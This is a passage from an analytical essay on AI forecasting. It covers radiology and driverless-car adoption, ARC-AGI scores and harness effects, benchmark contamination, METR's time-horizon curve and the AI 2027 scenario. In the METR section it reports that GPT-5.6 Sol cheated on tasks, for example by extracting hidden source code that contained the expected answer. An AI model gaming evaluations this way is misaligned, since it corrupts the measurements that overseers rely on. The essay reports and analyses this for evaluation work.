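Finally, demand for scans grew as reading them became faster. An earlier example is the switch from film to digital images around 2000, which raised radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The hospital laid off no radiologists. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient engines increased the use of coal. It is less clear how much of today's demand comes from AI. The population has aged, more Americans have health insurance,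 and Mousa cites an estimate from 2024 that only 48% of radiologists used AI. Some of the extra work may also come from false alarms, which a Spanish radiologist quoted by Xataka says cause AI to create more work than it saves.

### Driverless cars

The forecasts for driverless cars had firmer dates. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later the *Los Angeles Times* reported that robots could replace 1.7 million American truck drivers within a decade. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

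Some of the demonstrations were real achievements. In October 2015 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, sent a blind man alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel. Others were less impressive than they looked. A 2016 Tesla video showed a car driving itself through Silicon Valley, but the company's head of driver-assistance software later testified that engineers had mapped the route in advance and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park.

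Driverless cars also had something like a benchmark, because California required companies to report how often their test drivers took over from the software. Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.09 in 2018, so the distance between interventions grew from about 1,250 miles to 11,000, doubling roughly once a year. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. At the same pace, Waymo would reach that distance in 2024, after another five and a half doublings. The calculation is crude, since an intervention is not a crash and companies had some freedom in what they counted. Still, it gives a later and more accurate date than the forecasters did. They seem to have extrapolated from how impressive the demonstrations were.

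Rare events caused most of the delay. A car that handles 99.9% of situations can impress in a demonstration but still fails too often to be used as a taxi. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to consider that people might cross away from a crosswalk. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet while trying to pull over. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

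Such events are also hard to test for, so a successful demonstration drive does not show that a car is safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving would be needed. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same rate, r, would have a chance of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death, and that chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. The fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years, and a death on the way would mean driving much further.

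Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Ford never offered the car it had promised, and in 2022 it stopped investing in Argo AI, the company developing the software.

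The claim that software would drive passengers around a city without human help came true, but several years later than forecast. The forecasts about scale and jobs were much less accurate. Uber provides more rides and deliveries worldwide in an hour than Waymo provided rides in a week in early 2026, and more than two million Americans still drive heavy trucks for a living. Waymo's cars also can't go everywhere a human driver can. The company maps and tests each city before starting service there, and its cars can send requests for advice to people at a remote centre when the software can't determine how to handle a situation.

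### Capability, products and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built a general argument on cases like these in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A new method can raise benchmark scores within months, but a product has to work reliably in places its developers did not choose, and an organisation may have to rewrite its rules and retrain its staff before the product is much use. They point out that factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy on a similar timescale, even if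 its capabilities keep improving quickly.

Radiology fits this pattern closely. Neural networks matched people on ImageNet in 2015, more than a thousand products followed, and nine years later roughly half of radiologists were using them, mostly as assistants. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of users is a poor measure of use, in response to the objection that people took up chatbots far faster than electricity. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate the systems of 2026, but the distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

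The argument is much weaker for AI research itself. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and takes the fact that they are doing well as a reason for confidence about other jobs. But radiologists have protections that most workers lack, and an AI company that uses its own models to design the next ones meets hardly any of the obstacles that hospitals met. It can test a model on the same code and experiments it will use the model for, so it avoids the problem of a model failing at a hospital where it wasn't tested. No regulator has to approve each retrained version before the company's engineers use it, and no insurer has to cover its mistakes. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, while a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. The company also wants as much research as it can get, so cheaper research would lead it to do more.

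This is a good reply, and it means that slow adoption in hospitals and on the roads is evidence mainly about step 5, how quickly capable systems change the world, and much less about step 4, whether AI can speed up its own development. But AI development still faces some obstacles. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a test inside a laboratory can harm outsiders, which gives a company reason to slow down even when no regulator requires it. Two of radiology's problems would also arise in the laboratory: a model may score well for reasons unrelated to the skill its developers care about, and the tasks it does well may be only part of the job.

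## ARC-AGI and the exam benchmarks: what a high score measures

A neural network can score well at detecting disease in chest X-rays by recognising which hospital they came from. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted an AI test that ruled out such shortcuts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had skill of this kind. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

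### The grid puzzles

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, according to *ARCLE* (2024). One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and paint that one red. The puzzles draw only on what young children know about objects, counting and space. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system gains little by memorising the answers to others.

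For several years the test remained hard for AI, as Chollet had intended. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, and GPT-4o, a leading language model of 2024, scored 5%. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced that progress toward AGI had stalled and launched ARC Prize, which began as a contest and is now a foundation that runs the tests. The best entry that year scored 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), well short of the 85% needed to win $600,000.

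That December ARC Prize tested o3, a new OpenAI model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, and joined the company's livestream to announce the result. The model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", but he did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score below 30% on a harder version of the test, while a smart person would score over 95%.

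ARC Prize (2025) later described late 2024 as the moment when AI moved beyond pure memorisation. That seems fair, because the hidden puzzles had rules that were new to o3, and earlier models had failed them despite having far more factual knowledge than any person. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, as the benchmark's rules allowed, so some of its skill came from practice on the same kind of puzzle.

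### Harder versions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules, and the leading models' scores fell back to near zero. eWeek lists 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, which differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, scored under 3%. Chollet's forecast for o3 therefore looked sound, but he had overestimated people, who averaged about 60%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry of 2025 reached 24%, under tight computing limits that do not apply to commercial models. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%.

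For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the designers replaced the puzzles with small video games. Players get no instructions and have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says one reason for the change is that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles becomes open to overfitting once developers produce training data aimed at it. Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of particular examples instead of the general skill.

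The score depends on how many moves a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out the formula for each level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI's score on a level is the human number of moves divided by the AI's, squared, with a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 earns 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. The human number was at first taken from the second-best of ten first-time players. In March, every leading model scored below 1%. Squaring lowers weak scores, but it doesn't fully explain results that low. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI after five times the human number of moves, and a model that finished a level just inside that limit would still earn 4%, so an average below 1% means the models failed most of the test outright.

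ARC Prize (2026) advertised scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for AI. The 100% means that people could solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. That is the score for finishing every level in about 1.4 times the reference number of moves.

The scores then rose faster than they had on either earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Alberto Romero, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that if one extended the line "the way the AI guys like to do", models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and in November TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor had scored 100%, which ARC Prize had confirmed. On this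 test, extending the curve (step 3 of the five from a score to a transformed world) predicted later results better than the low starting scores did. TecStudio does not state which harness produced the 100%, and the choice of harness greatly affects ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### One model, two scores on one day

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same hidden games.

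The harnesses differed in how they handled memory. A language model retains nothing between moves unless the harness supplies it again. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it grows too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

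OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

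ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model works through before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra's earlier reasoning was available to it, extra reasoning effort added little to its score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% score compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7%.

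Which figure is right depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The adapter comes closer to what OpenAI's customers use. A person who had to play with no memory except a notepad would also do worse, and few people would take the lower score as a measure of that person's intelligence. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, provided the tester reports them along with the cost.

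An experiment with Duke University shows why he draws it there. With a harness hand-written for one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill came from the people who wrote the harness. A general-purpose harness is harder to judge. Strands Agents, which makes one, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with its official 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, much of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra came from the software around the models.

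OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its table of results put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote explaining that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. News outlets, including TNW by its own admission, repeated the comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, an increase of about eightfold instead of thirteenfold, which is still a very large gain in two months.

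ARC Prize agreed that Astra had surpassed human players on the foundation's measure of efficiency. In the adapter, the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is easier to beat than the second-best of ten, so scores from spring and autumn may not be quite comparable. But the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) notes that the two scores do not settle whether Astra meets that definition.

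### Faults in the tests

A score can also mislead when nobody disputes the harness. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Those projects are public, so a model's training data may include both the problems and their solutions. When OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, it found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and concluded that the scores no longer measured coding ability.

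The audit also covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about one in six of the whole set. A model that writes its own correct solution may fail such a test, while one that remembers the original solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, remembering more of the original solutions could therefore raise a model's score more than programming better would.

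Researchers can rarely measure how much exposure to old material affects scores, but OpenAI's launch page for Astra offers some evidence. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on it and Astra 100%. OpenAI worried that the models might already have been exposed to these vulnerabilities, so it built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Sol's score fell to 5.5% and Astra's to 39.0%. The recent problems may be harder, so memory need not explain the whole drop. Astra scored about seven times as high as Sol on the recent problems, compared with about 1.3 times as high on the old ones, so the old test alone would have understated the difference between the two models.

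A company can also train a model for a type of question without showing it the actual test questions. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but it scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

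Errors in an answer key usually make models look worse than they are. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some errors, but not all, cause right answers to be marked wrong. If scores on a flawed test level off at 80%, a sceptic may mistake the effect of errors in the answer key for a limit of AI.

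Even a test with clean questions and correct answers may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and agreed definition of it. More than a quarter relied on questions chosen for convenience. For example, an exam that students sit without calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

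Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests matter most when scores are close. In OpenAI's launch table, four models score between 89.2% and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The hidden set has 120 puzzles, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. That is nearly as large as the 3.3-point gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores, so their order is very weak evidence of which model is better.

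ARC-AGI is based on a clearer definition than most benchmarks, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Results across the series give this objection some support. Models came close to a perfect score on the first version, then scored almost nothing on the second and later on the third, although the same people designed these versions to test the same kind of intelligence. If the first version measured general skill at learning, high scores on it should have carried over better to the later ones.

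Test designers also prefer questions that are easy to mark. METR examined the consequences in August 2025 by giving 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's researchers judged that none of this code was ready to use. It had problems such as missing documentation and untidy structure, which they estimated would take a person 26 minutes on average to fix. The model is long out of date, but the difficulty remains wherever a program marks the work, because a program can check whether code runs much more easily than whether other people can maintain it.

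GPT-6.2 Astra is a more recent example of uneven gains. It had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but according to TecStudio it did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding tests, and users complained that it interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. These are impressions, and some of the trouble may come from OpenAI's late changes before release. But they do show that step 2, which goes from the tested ability to unscored work, can fail even when a model has mastered a test of adapting to new situations.

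### Low scores were a poor guide too

None of these faults accounts for the overall rise. After Epoch corrected FrontierMath, models scored higher than ever. The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. In March of that year, the ARC-AGI-3 paper had called its own benchmark the only unsaturated test of its kind, which was no longer true by the autumn. Some tests have lasted longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

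People who took low scores as evidence of a lasting limit have made poor forecasts. Six months before o3's result, ARC Prize announced that progress toward AGI had stalled. Its staff later expected even an AI that could finish the ARC-AGI-3 games to need many more moves than a person, and they have since acknowledged that Astra needed fewer. Low scores mislead in part because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for current AI, so a launch score near zero partly reflects the search for weaknesses. A steep climb from that point also exaggerates how fast AI is improving in general, because the designers left out what models could already do.

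Work on open mathematical problems avoids many of these difficulties, because a model cannot have seen a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI's launch page describes two results on the gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 and 2014 mathematicians showed that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result concerns unusually large gaps, where Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood for more than eighty years. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about whether a set of loops can cover every link in a network exactly twice.

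Outsiders have confirmed some of these claims more fully than others. The best-documented check concerns problem 728, about the divisibility of factorials, on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each step. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, accepted that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He added that people had needed to work out what Erdős meant to ask, and that similar results had already been proved by similar methods.

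OpenAI published the proofs of the prime-gap results with its own verification materials so that other mathematicians can check them, but its announcement names nobody outside the company who had done so. OpenAI mentions the cycle double cover result only in passing, in its article on game scores, and names no outside check there either. For now, these results depend more on OpenAI's word than the Erdős proof does.

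Someone also has to check that a result is new, which a program like Lean cannot do. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. There is also a question about how much of a more recent OpenAI paper is new. Mowshowitz reports that it may contain new mathematical theory, which would be a larger achievement than solving a problem someone else had posed, but that a dispute over what the paper should have cited puts this in doubt.

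## METR's time-horizon curve and the AI 2027 forecast

METR devised the time horizon to compare models released many years apart, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and recent programming agents, because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly. Its plot of these horizons is probably the best-known curve in AI forecasting. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, used the plot to forecast when AI systems could take over AI research.

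### How METR builds the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 automatically marked tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

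METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person raises less than the ordinary mean would be raised. For 21 tasks without human times, METR used its researchers' estimates.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

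p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses h and β to fit the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and β at 1, a model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 9% of 167-hour tasks (a working month).

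Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR first estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelance contractor would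 be, so they needed longer than someone who already knew the code.

### The values and their limits

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives new values for 14 models. The table shows some of them, along with the original value for GPT-2 and two later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
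| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

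In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high.

The doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. It is 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024, the smallest of the three groups. At those rates, the horizon grows in one year by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively.

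METR's choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. The doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days on the older, smaller set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, a few more successes or failures can change its measured horizon by many hours.

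Cheating also made the measurements harder. In June, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs, so it reflected the scoring policy as much as the model's skill.

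By September METR was relying on other tests. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, summarised in METR (2026), used five tasks chosen for their bearing on AI research, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. METR had added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially.

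### From a horizon to a date

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to 167 hours, a working month, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. An AI with that horizon might be able to become familiar with a project as a new colleague does.

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Reaching 167 hours at 80% reliability takes about 5.4 doublings, starting from the four-hour horizon that technology writer Ramez Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). The dates below are calculated from May 2026, when METR published its measurement of the model.

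| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50% success | From 4 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 300 days: March 2027 | 477 days: August 2027 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 443 days: July 2027 | 704 days: April 2028 |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 665 days: March 2028 | 1,058 days: March 2029 |

The dates span two years, although all of them come from METR's measurements and assume steady exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for the 50% horizon was mid-2029. They thought 2027 more likely if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, but were not very confident in a trend based on seven models.

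So far the faster trend has been more accurate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a forecast from the start of 2026, when Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. The forecast was that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would stay below about 15. METR soon put Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had passed 15 hours.

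### How AI 2027 used the curve

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American AI company. In March 2027 the company builds a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best human engineers at the programming needed for AI research, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The company develops a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence by the end of the year.

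A technical supplement explained how the forecasters estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of its two methods extended METR's curve. The forecasters estimated how long a horizon such a coder would need, allowed for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real engineering, and calculated when the curve would reach that horizon. They gave roughly equal weight to an ordinary exponential and to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The other method estimated when AI would match people on a benchmark of research engineering, then added time for each skill that the benchmark left out.

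AI 2027 uses METR's curve to date the start of an intelligence explosion to March 2027, but its forecast for the months after that rests on separate assumptions about how AI research speeds up. It estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides by how much AI would speed up research. It assumes that superhuman coders would make AI research about five times as fast, so four years of human progress would take less than ten months. The pace would rise again as each better system took over.

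AI 2027 did not claim certainty about its timeline. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for human-level AI had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

### Which curve to extend

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the supplement. He objected that the faster curve had little support in the data and that choosing it largely determined the forecast.

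Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, about where Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 13 doublings away. If each doubling takes four and a half months, the model's successors reach that horizon in January 2030, but if only the first takes that long and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they reach it in December 2027.

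On the faster curve, the horizon required of a superhuman coder also hardly affects the forecast date. Raising the requirement to a thousand working years adds nearly four years to the forecast on the ordinary exponential, but less than eight months on the faster curve. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 / (1 − 0.9)), and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The faster curve therefore gives a date before 2029, however demanding the definition of a superhuman coder.

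Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but he defended a curve that bends upward. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that could do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Kwa and colleagues also note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. The argument is valid, but it assumes that such an AI will exist, and it gives no reason to think the curve will bend at a horizon of one day, early enough to matter for 2027, rather than at one century.

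METR compared several curves fitted to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also rejected the S-shaped curve that many sceptics expect, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

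A year later Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the question with more models and more measures: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics results, an index from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line again meant steady doubling.

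Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked it against the next six months of results, then added another observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing single results changed which curve performed best.

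Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models such as o3. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not trained for. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

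Epoch's result supports the AI 2027 forecasters on one point, because growth since 2023 was faster than a single steady trend would allow. It also supports titotal, because the best fit was one change of pace when companies adopted a new method, which does not imply that each later doubling will be shorter than the last. Several continuously bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Epoch also notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers.

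### Reliability and the limits of research

In May 2025 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized METR's measure. They argued that a 50% success rate is too low for work people depend on, and that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

METR responds to the complaint about the 50% success bar by pointing out that the trend is almost the same at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

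Requiring higher reliability therefore delays the forecast date, possibly by a long time, without changing the slope of the trend. In the worked example with β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of ten minutes. Reaching a 99% horizon of one working month takes ten doublings, which would end in late 2028 at the fastest of METR's rates and in 2031 at the slowest. This calculation extends the fitted curve well beyond what METR has tested, and it assumes that the job requires 99% reliability, which many jobs don't. If a program can easily check an answer, a model that succeeds half the time can often try again, although this does not help with the tasks it always fails.

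The objection about human time is harder to dismiss. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A forecast about AI research therefore needs a horizon for AI research, but METR's original tasks mainly cover the programming part of that work.

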